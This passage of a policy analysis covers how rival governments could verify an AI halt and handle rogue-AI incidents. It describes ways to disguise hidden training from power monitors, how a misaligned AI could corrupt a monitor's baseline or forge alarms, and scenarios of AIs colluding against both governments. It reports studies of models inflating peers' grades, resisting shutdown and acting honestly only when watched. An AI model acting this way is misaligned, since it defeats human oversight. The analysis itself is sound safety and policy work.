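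They then tried eight ways to disguise the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step at random, which hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught 87 percent of these runs. In a small real training run, the disguise also took 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power readings came from a model of a data centre, not a real one, and other work with a regular cycle can look like training.

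*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work a power meter could miss. Different calculations use different amounts of energy, so a cheat can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for secret work. Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips, the paper found that a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic. With the strictest additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent.

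Even 5.9 percent may be too much for a large site. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 30 days at full capacity, and 5.9 percent of that is $1.5 \times 10^{24}$, more than the draft treaty allows. These are worst cases that a real cheat might not achieve, and the hidden training would also have to disguise the rhythm of its power use, but a power meter still should not be the only check.

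Inspectors can also recompute samples of the declared work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for companies that pay someone else to train or run a model. The provider divides the work into blocks and records a hash of each block's data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The customer later picks some blocks and repeats the calculation. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the records since, and if the results agree to within a small rounding error, the provider did the calculation it described. States could use the same approach, but whoever repeats the work needs the model, the data and the code, which are the things a laboratory most wants to protect. Recomputing samples also can't reveal undeclared work.

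Taps on network cables could help with undeclared work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that makes a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. It can later demand the original data behind some of them, for examination in a protected facility. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, the chance that $k$ random checks find at least one is

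$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If one record in a thousand is false, checking a sample of 3,200 would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If one in a million is false, the chance drops to 0.3 percent. Sampling should therefore catch a state that regularly smuggles out the results of secret work, but it would probably miss a single message from an AI to an accomplice.

The device would also remove hidden signals from the timing and technical headers of the traffic. Glass splitters in the cable would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other might have altered. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but in June 2026 it was still a design. It would make it hard to send the results of secret computing out of the building over the monitored cables, but it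 would not stop the computing itself.

### Was it an accident?

After an incident, investigators need to check a state's claim about its intent, which meters can't measure. They can instead rerun the agent by giving the same model the recorded instructions and seeing whether it takes similar steps. If a person had typed commands halfway through and later deleted them from the log, the model would probably not reproduce what followed. Some randomness is normal, so investigators would have to repeat the run many times. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out that the state had trained the model to attack, or had worded a harmless-looking task to make an attack likely.

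Checking a rival's claims about its AI systems requires talking to the staff. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most advanced AI research, few enough to interview a meaningful share. Interviews give away less about a model than a copy of its weights would, but a government can coach or threaten its employees. Whistleblowers face a worse problem, because a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to the US government could go to prison for spying, as could an American who reported one to the Chinese government. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, confidential whistleblower programmes. A joint office that both governments had legally authorised to receive reports would be safer for whistleblowers than a foreign embassy, but engineers would have to believe that the authorisation protected them.

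Neither China nor the United States yet has outsiders in its laboratories whom the other could trust. China's current rules let regulators examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Newer, non-binding Chinese guidance warns of models that deceive evaluators or escape from tests. American companies agreed in September 2026 to work with independent auditors, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). That agreement is voluntary and purely domestic. Beijing has little reason to trust an auditor hired by OpenAI, though sharing the auditors' methods might be a good first step.

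### Is the model contained?

To prove that a model is contained, a government would have to show that no copy exists anywhere else. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At 100 gigabits a second, a common speed for a data centre's external links, a copy could leave in 80 seconds, and a network tap installed the next day would show no sign of the transfer.

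Laboratories could make such a theft slower and easier to notice by limiting how fast data can leave their networks. At 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take more than nine days. Such a limit would be practical for a research model that few people use, but not for one that serves millions of customers. Even with the limit, someone could carry the weights out on a disk. An honest government could say that it has found no copy outside and show how it searched, but this would not prove to a rival that no copy exists.

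### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector with enough access to check a claim may also have enough to steal a model or a military secret. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if its claims about its AI are true.

Nuclear inspectors dealt with a similar problem by measuring as little as possible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which the 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told them apart by the pattern of neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz rightly object that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI will do harm. But inspectors can check a halt in much the same way, by measuring electric current.

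Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both states, to check claims about the model itself. Suppose China wants to show that a new model can't help anyone make biological weapons. While its engineers train the model, trusted equipment records hashes of the weights and data. China later brings an encrypted copy to the neutral centre, where software confirms that it matches the hashes. The centre then runs American tests on the model and releases only the results, which keeps the weights secret from the Americans and the tests secret from the Chinese. The tests have to stay secret because they may contain dangerous knowledge and because China could otherwise train the model to pass them.

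Parts of this already work. Recent Nvidia chips include "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic did this with private data from more than one organisation. Harack considers the technology good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. Like off-switches, new security features on chips would take years to spread, and nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices on the network might take only months to build, but the neutral centre would still need a site, guards and rules that both governments accept.

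Such a centre would also be a very attractive target because it would hold both countries' secrets in one building. Governments will probably want to exempt their most sensitive computers. MIRI's draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to these computers and relies more on automated checks. That may be the only way to get militaries to agree, but it would make a military laboratory the obvious place to hide a banned project.

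### When the AI tampers with the evidence

An honest government may still give inspectors false evidence if a misaligned AI has altered it. Most work on verification assumes instead that the state is trying to cheat. The AI could also hide what it is doing from both governments at once, and neither would have a reason to accuse the other of lying.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A program trained on these recordings raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours. The experiment assumed a cheat who controlled all the software on the chip but could not touch the probe. A misaligned AI in a data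 centre would be in much the same position, unless it could persuade a technician to help.

The check's weak point was the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm's threshold, the monitor missed every sample of one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms that would have warned the inspectors, and it still passed a test in which they ran undisguised training. An AI already running on the machines when inspectors made the recording could cause this failure without the owner's knowledge.

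Inspectors should therefore make the recording on machines they have wiped and reloaded from trusted copies. They should test the alarm with both disguised and obvious training. Kimpson and colleagues also warn against relying on activity readings from the operator's own chips, since the operator could falsify them, and so might an AI that had taken over the software. Each country could keep its own meter on the same cable and store the readings on equipment that no AI can reach. If either side used an AI to analyse the readings, it would have to trust that AI as well.

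A misaligned AI might also trigger a false alarm. It could make the power used by permitted work rise and fall about once a second, so that the meter readings looked like training. Washington would accuse Beijing of breaking the agreement, Beijing would truthfully deny it, and a halt that threatened the AI might collapse. The suspicious machines should therefore be switched off and inspected before either government treats an alarm as a violation.

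### What a checked notice is worth

In the power grid example, the rival's notice blaming its own runaway agents raised the estimated chance of a rogue AI only from 43 to 60 percent, because the notice could have been a cover story. The rival would send such a notice in 60 percent of cases where it was true and 30 percent of cases where it was false.

Now suppose that investigators can check the notice by examining sealed logs, rerunning the agents and interviewing staff. If they expose four out of five false notices, the share of state attacks with a convincing cover story drops from 30 to 6 percent. If every true notice passes, the odds become

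$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid E, N)}{P(\text{state} \mid E, N)} = \frac{0.60}{0.06} \times \frac{3}{4} = 7.5$$

where $E$ is the earlier evidence and $N$ is now a notice that has passed the checks. Odds of 7.5 to 1 are a chance of 88 percent. Of 700 such attacks, 300 would come from rogue AIs and produce 180 true notices, while the 400 state attacks would produce only 24 false ones that passed. A president could reasonably hold back from retaliation and offer help on that basis, provided the checks finished in time. They might take days if the two governments had agreed on access beforehand, and much longer if negotiations began only after the attack.

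Tampering would weaken this result. If the AI altered the evidence so that half of the true notices failed the checks, the chance of a rogue AI attack after a notice passed would be 79 percent. Without tampering, only false notices fail, so a failure would prove that the rival had lied. With tampering, 30 percent of rogue AI attacks and 24 percent of state attacks would produce a notice that failed, and the chance of a rogue AI attack after a failure would be 48 percent, slightly higher than before the notice arrived. A president who retaliated because the rival had failed an inspection would therefore be wrong almost half the time.

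## AI systems that advise, negotiate or inspect for both sides

Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power grid. An AI in Washington reads the logs and drafts a notice. A second AI, in Beijing, translates the notice, compares it with the grid's records and advises the leadership on whether to believe it. Months later, AIs help both governments negotiate limits and then search power readings for signs of cheating. People approve every step, but they rely mostly on what an AI has told them.

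A misaligned AI in one of these jobs could mislead an honest official into sending a false message, so it would not need to forge one. Attribution, notification, shutdown and verification all have this weakness. Governments would normally guard against it by comparing the two sides' accounts, but that fails if the AIs on both sides cooperate.

### Two scenarios in which AIs write the treaty

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how such cooperation could end. It is a scenario, so it can show how events might fit together but is not evidence that they will happen. AIs arrange a treaty in both of its endings.

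In the ending where the race continues, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, with somewhat different aims, and they agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other is building terrifying weapons, and the generals hand over more control to keep up. By 2029 both countries are heavily armed. The AIs then propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that would work for the good of both nations. The two countries make the switch under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. Verification would not have helped, because both countries did install the model they had promised.

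In the other ending, only the Chinese AI is misaligned. The American AI suspects this, and Washington offers Beijing tests to run on Chinese computers. The Chinese AI passes, perhaps because it has long been in charge of security there. It then secretly offers the American AI a bargain to divide the resources of space. The two AIs write a decoy treaty for the public, and Consensus-1 is to enforce both the treaty and the bargain. The American AI reports everything to the White House, which goes along with the plan. China's leaders hear only about the treaty, and their own AI later helps to overthrow them. A Chinese official who read this would conclude that even an honest American AI offers China no protection.

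AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later scenario in which three American companies are about a month apart in AI development. A misaligned American AI, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and joins forces with the leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned. When a memo about Agent-4 leaks, the White House orders Agent-4 and a competitor's AI, Elara-3, to examine each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that people would have needed months to devise. Elara-3, which is aligned, correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. They judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president shuts it down. When Chinese experts ask their own AI about the published results, it encourages them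 to doubt the Americans.

Agent-4 survives by spreading its weights across the internet and offering help to governments that fear American dominance, much like the AI in Carl Shulman's account. More than a dozen countries start using it. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, Agent-4 negotiates with the Chinese AI and Elara-3. They agree that the Chinese AI will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. A public arms control treaty hides the deal from everyone except top American officials.

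The same group published both stories, and the later one borrowed Consensus-1 from the earlier, so their similar endings do not make either story more likely. The later story's author, named only as Steven, tried two endings without a secret deal and ran into problems with both. He could not tell whether this reflected a lack of imagination or something real. Daniel Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but added that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

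### Would AIs with different aims work together?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, argues that setting two misaligned AIs against each other would fail, even though they would probably want different things. People control resources that all the AIs want, such as computers and energy. If the AIs took these, they would have far more to divide among themselves than people would ever offer one of them to inform on the others.

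The AIs would still need a way to make and keep a deal. The essay suggests that very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' actions. They might also be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that served them all. People could not join such a deal because they can't verify what an AI wants, and if they could, they would have built an aligned one.

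The essay describes these methods as plausible but unnecessary. It compares people to a tribe trying to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other, but they meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and they understand each other better. Whatever the tribe offers one, the other has time to hear about it and make a better offer. AIs that exchanged thousands of messages with each other for every one they exchanged with a person would have the same advantage.

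A reader objected that the colonial powers did fight each other, and that native peoples' choice of ally affected how they fared. Britain and France fought repeatedly in North America, with native allies on both sides. The same reader expected that AIs with some concern for people would form a coalition with them, which misaligned AIs would have to oppose. Another reader pointed out that much software handles one request and then forgets it, and that a system with no memory and no knowledge of who is asking can hardly conspire. That objection is good for an AI that translates single messages, but weaker for one that advises a president through a crisis lasting weeks.

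The AIs would also have trouble trusting each other. Gatlen, a blogger who responded to *AI 2027*, doubts that a weaker AI could tell whether a stronger one was cheating while the two designed their joint successor, because the stronger one would know far more. Combining two AIs' aims in one system may be extremely hard, and people might notice while the AIs were working on it.

Gatlen considers a simpler deal. Suppose an open fight would have a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of leaving only the stronger and a 10 percent chance of leaving only the weaker. They could instead hold a lottery in which the loser is deleted, with the stronger having an 80 percent chance of winning and the weaker 20 percent. Each would double its chance of surviving. But the loser would have every reason to back out, and nobody could force it to accept deletion.

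Consensus-1 is meant to solve this problem. The two countries replace their chips gradually and at the same pace, so an AI that backed out partway would have to fight the part of its own country's infrastructure that already ran Consensus-1, as well as all of its rival's. Until the replacement was well under way, though, little would hold the AIs to the deal. They would also have to know how to give a new AI exactly the aims they wanted, which people can't yet do. The alliance argument is therefore much stronger for superhuman AIs than for the models governments could use as advisers now.

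### Nuclear crises at King's College London

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how existing models behave as national leaders. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games in which two nuclear powers confront each other. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

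On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options between complete surrender and all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
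|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the game's accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. After a model took nuclear action, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

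The study's accident rule occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the choice. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. A government that has lost control of an AI is in a similar position, because it knows that it didn't order the AI's actions and its rival doesn't. The models sometimes treated the rival's ignorance as an opportunity. In one game Claude reasoned that its accident "(which they don't know was accidental) may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. An AI adviser that reasoned this way might well recommend against sending the rival a notice.

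GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons more often under time pressure, in all of the games with a deadline compared with 17 percent of those without one. Payne could not entirely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, officials who test an adviser only in unhurried exercises could misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

Each model played a side only 14 times, so a single game could change its percentages by seven points. Payne had also given the fictional leaders personalities, one of them fond of risk, and the models made decisions rather than advising someone else. Newer models have since surpassed all three. The games did not test collusion either, though when Claude played a copy of itself, the two reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and one had won by the seventh. Reasoning alike didn't make them cooperate, but their instructions had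 cast them as enemies.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that results like Payne's indicate little danger. It repeats the widely reported figure that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time, but 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. The commentary's main argument is that no leader would let an AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons or blindly follow its advice. That is probably right, and Washington and Beijing have already agreed to keep that decision under human control. But an AI can do harm much earlier without being given any decision, as the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo did. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne likewise worries less about handing nuclear codes to a chatbot than about models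 that support human strategists.

### Do AI systems protect each other?

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to collusion. They gave a model a routine task, such as grading another AI's work or clearing files off a server. If the model did the task properly, the other AI would be shut down or deleted. The model also learned how well it had worked with the other AI before.

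All eight AI models tested, five American and three Chinese, protected another AI in some of the trials by inflating its grades, interfering with its shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. In the most extreme case the rate reached 99 percent. Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other AI. Some models graded honestly only when they thought people were watching, which would be a serious fault in an inspector.

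*Peer Preservation in LLMs* later repeated the main experiments with five of the models. It found the same general pattern, including that models protected another AI more when they had a good working relationship with it, but could not confirm how strong the effect was. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. It also tested four models with the other AI replaced by a human employee who would lose their job over a bad grade. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

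This behaviour looks more like reluctance to get a colleague into trouble than loyalty among AIs. That is less frightening but still bad in an inspector. Governments could reduce it by giving AI inspectors no memory of earlier work with the systems they inspect. Clear instructions may help too. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* describes simple tests in which models always accepted their own shutdown when their instructions contained no conflicting goals. But an AI hiding its aims would also accept shutdown in a test.

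AIs have also helped each other outside the laboratory. According to the replication, OpenAI's agents set up a message board without permission during the Hugging Face incident and took unauthorised actions on each other's behalf. But those agents all came from one company, and there is no known case of American and Chinese AIs working together against both governments.

An AI adviser can also do damage on its own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled material. An AI that mislabelled a few records from an attack could lead investigators to suspect the wrong country.

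### Why governments would use AI anyway

Governments could keep AI out of all this work, but they might be too slow without it. Reading the 481 million records in Anthropic's wider search at one minute each would have taken about 4,000 people a full working year. Hugging Face saved days by using AI, and a government deciding whether to retaliate may not have days to spare. If one government used AI and its rival did not, the rival would have to accept or reject claims it had no time to check.

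An honest AI has an advantage over a dishonest one because, as the AI Futures Project notes, a false account has to be made to fit all the facts. In one part of *AI 2027*, researchers use this to expose a misaligned AI by isolating several copies and asking each the same detailed questions about its earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. A government could do the same with an AI adviser whose conclusions seemed suspicious.

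People can also check some of an AI's findings much faster than they could have made them. If an AI picks out ten records that show when an intruder got in, an engineer only has to read those ten. But if the AI reports that it found nothing, the engineer would have to repeat the whole search to be sure. A misaligned inspector would therefore be less likely to be caught omitting evidence than inventing it. Governments could plant known violations among the records and see whether the AI reports them. This would catch a careless AI, but a capable one might recognise the planted violations and report only those.

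An AI's warning deserves more weight than its assurance that a rival's system is harmless. Officials could let a warning prompt a search or a short halt, but not accept the assurance as sufficient proof.

### Keeping people in the important steps

A human signature adds little if everything the person has read came from one AI. Before a government sends a notice or acts on one, a person should check part of the raw evidence on a computer that the AI cannot alter. A person should also write and translate the sentence saying whether anyone ordered the attack. This takes some time, but human translators were quick enough for the hotline in 1967.

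Treaties need human attention for a different reason. In both scenarios, inspectors could have confirmed that each country kept its public promises, and the treaty would still have served the AIs, because it promised to hand enforcement to a new AI whose real aims no person could check. Governments could refuse any such clause. They would give up a possible benefit, since Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that a jointly designed AI could one day enforce a treaty between states that don't trust each other at all. But this would be safe only once people could reliably give an AI the aims they intended.

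### Simple tools and separate systems

The simplest ways to verify a halt need no AI. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between most of the remaining chips, because inspectors can check both by looking. American and Chinese engineers could take apart a power meter together and agree on how it works, which they can't do with a large AI model. These methods can verify only physical facts, however.

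For questions that require judgment, governments could use several AIs from different developers. Suppose that an AI inspector misses 10 percent of violations. If a second one also misses 10 percent and their errors are independent, both miss only

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1 percent. But the two might share a blind spot, perhaps because their developers used similar training data. If half of each inspector's misses come from a blind spot that covers 5 percent of all violations, they will both miss about 5.3 percent. A third inspector with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 5.0 percent.

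The two countries' models may not be very independent of each other. If Chinese developers have copied American models, as Washington alleges, a Chinese inspector might repeat an American one's mistakes. Including older models and programs of a completely different kind would help. The inspectors should also run on separate computers. In *AI 2027*, China uses older models to test its suspect AI, but in data centres whose security the suspect AI controls.

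### Paying an AI to inform

Governments could also reward an AI for reporting another. Suppose that several AIs are considering a conspiracy, which succeeds only if all of them keep quiet. Success is worth $V$ to each, failure is worth nothing, and an AI that reports the others receives a reward $R$. If an AI thinks that the others will all keep quiet with probability $q$, it does better to report them when

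$$R > qV$$

Suppose that a successful conspiracy is worth $V = 100$ to an AI, that the reward for reporting it is $R = 20$, and that each of the other AIs would keep quiet 90 percent of the time. With only one other AI, the chance $q$ that all the others keep quiet is 90 percent, so $qV$ is 90 and joining the conspiracy is much better than reporting it. With 16 others that decide independently, $q$ falls to $0.9^{16}$, or about 19 percent, so $qV$ is about 18.5 and reporting becomes slightly better. If those 16 are copies of one model and always decide alike, $q$ stays at 90 percent and the reward is too small to make reporting the better choice.

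How much an AI stands to gain from a successful conspiracy matters just as much. An AI that hoped for a share of the universe might value success a million times more than any reward people could offer, and it would then take more than 130 independent AIs to make reporting the conspiracy worthwhile. Rewards are better suited to AIs with modest aims, or to conspiracies that probably wouldn't succeed anyway. It is also unclear what an AI would accept as a reward, and why it would trust people to deliver it.

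A reward for reporting also gives a misaligned AI a reason to accuse an honest one, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027* to protect itself. Governments should reward only evidence that people or simple tools can confirm. Even then, Beijing might dismiss an American AI's report about a Chinese system as a trick, as China's leaders do in the same scenario. Beijing would have more reason to believe a second Chinese AI, built by a different company and running on computers that the accused system had never controlled.

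## What makes rival governments join, and leave

These measures can work only if both governments adopt and maintain them. The United States and China have twice started official talks on the risks of AI. The first talks ended after one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. The second began in September 2026 and were under strain within two months.

### The Geneva talks

A summit between Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023 prepared the way for the talks. Four people who were in Geneva describe the talks in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

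Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, gives two explanations in the same article. Chinese officials tend to suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability, and they had different plans for AI. American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can, while Beijing was steering its companies towards uses in factories, robots and internet-connected devices, so loss of control seemed "a bit abstract" to Chinese officials. Sullivan believed Xi accepted the need to cooperate but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

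Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as they claimed. He thinks China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen different goals for AI. The two accounts are compatible, because a government short of chips will want to talk about chips first, whatever it thinks of runaway AI.

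The choice of delegates didn't help the US-China talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), attributes the trouble to the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says instead that both governments staffed the channel with generalists, and gives this as the main reason it did not survive the change of US president in January 2025. Sullivan says that he urged Trump's team to continue the talks and that they didn't seem particularly interested. The next formal session came 28 months after Geneva, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the gap.

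### What changed in Beijing

Chinese regulators began writing about loss of control four months after their diplomats had called it academic. A September 2024 safety framework said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents.

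In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a guide that followed in September, which sorts incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity and covers each stage from prevention to recovery. But they find that Chinese rules still mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards for models that reach a dangerous level of ability.

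On July 17, 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The wording comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging quotations published by MIRI, which wants an international agreement. The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* are more cautious. Rebecca Arcesati notes that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control in connection with AI, but adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu thinks Chinese leaders have more reason to discuss safety now that their models are near the frontier, partly because they want foreign customers to trust them. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

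### What changed in Washington

Anthropic's Mythos model had more effect on the Trump administration than Sullivan's advice. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of large American banks, was alarmed by how vulnerable the banks were, and privately recommended that the government review new models before release. Within weeks, officials were exploring an emergency channel with China.

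A June executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable from the market.

Mythos also worried Beijing. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that it could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Both governments feared the same model, but mainly as a weapon that somebody might use. Bessent said he wanted the talks to keep such models away from non-state actors. That fear is enough to justify a line for warnings, but a government that fears only hackers has little reason to accept a shutdown or inspections designed for an AI with aims of its own. President Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax" in September,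 as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported.

### Words and policy

Soon after Xi's remarks, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow frontier model development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. China's foreign ministry responded two days later that "fear-mongering" served nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily compared the three men's proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before inviting anyone.

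Xi may still have meant what he said in July. Beijing could take the danger seriously and still reject Amodei's proposals, since his essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them, and to cut off its access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On the day of the foreign ministry's response, Chinese regulators published a new version of their safety framework. It warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (The Straits Times, *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). Amodei had given the same danger as his reason for slowing down.

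A government's priorities are easier to judge from the sacrifices it accepts than from its speeches. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while regulators finished their rules, so Beijing can accept delays in releasing AI products, but there is no sign that it would accept delays in training them. The current five-year plan puts the spread of AI first and aims to integrate it into 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But he also supports restricting systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Such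 a restriction is close to a red line on misaligned AI, and it would be a more promising subject for talks than a general slowdown.

The US government's actions have been stricter than its words. The president called the danger a hoax, but his government kept an American model off the market. Chinese officials trying to predict American policy have as much contradictory evidence as Americans trying to predict Chinese policy.

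### Chips and trade

Chips helped derail the Geneva talks, but they hardly came up when Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The American side had ruled out negotiating export controls that concern national security. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes Beijing's calm to growing confidence in its own chips. Forecasters expect foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 to 21 percent in a year.

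The calm ended on Monday, November 16, when Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, and the rules took effect on Thursday, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. The presidents still promised to cooperate on AI. But Guo Shan of Hutong Research, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks safety talks have become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Bessent and the Commerce Department were openly quarrelling over export controls, and Guo says Beijing no longer knows whom to talk to.

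Beijing has also learned that pressure can work. In September 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China responded in October with controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and within weeks both governments suspended their measures for a year. Bishop (2025), in *Outcomes of Trump-Xi meeting; No deal yet for Nvidia chips; Gaokao*, believes this was the first time Washington had made concessions on export controls in trade negotiations with China. Chinese negotiators might reasonably try the same tactic with AI safety, refusing to meet until they get a concession on chips.

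The AI talks are particularly exposed to this because they take place under the trade consultations, so a dispute over soybeans could lead to the cancellation of a session on escaped agents. But the arrangement also gives AI a regular place on the agenda and puts Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who can reach their presidents, in charge of it. Moving the incident line to technical agencies, while leaving the politics with Bessent and He, would keep that advantage and reduce the risk from trade disputes.

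A misaligned AI could gain from the chip dispute without knowing about it. Every new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to hide which chips they use and where. If an AI escaped onto smuggled or secretly rented chips, their operators could not report it without incriminating themselves. If Beijing also suspended the talks, the two sides would take longer to agree on which incidents to report, giving the AI more time before anyone shared a warning.

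### A crisis over Taiwan

China has suspended talks with the United States over Taiwan even when the talks concerned a shared danger. After Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended talks on climate change, which threatens both countries. The climate talks resumed after about three months, but the main military contacts took more than a year to resume. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

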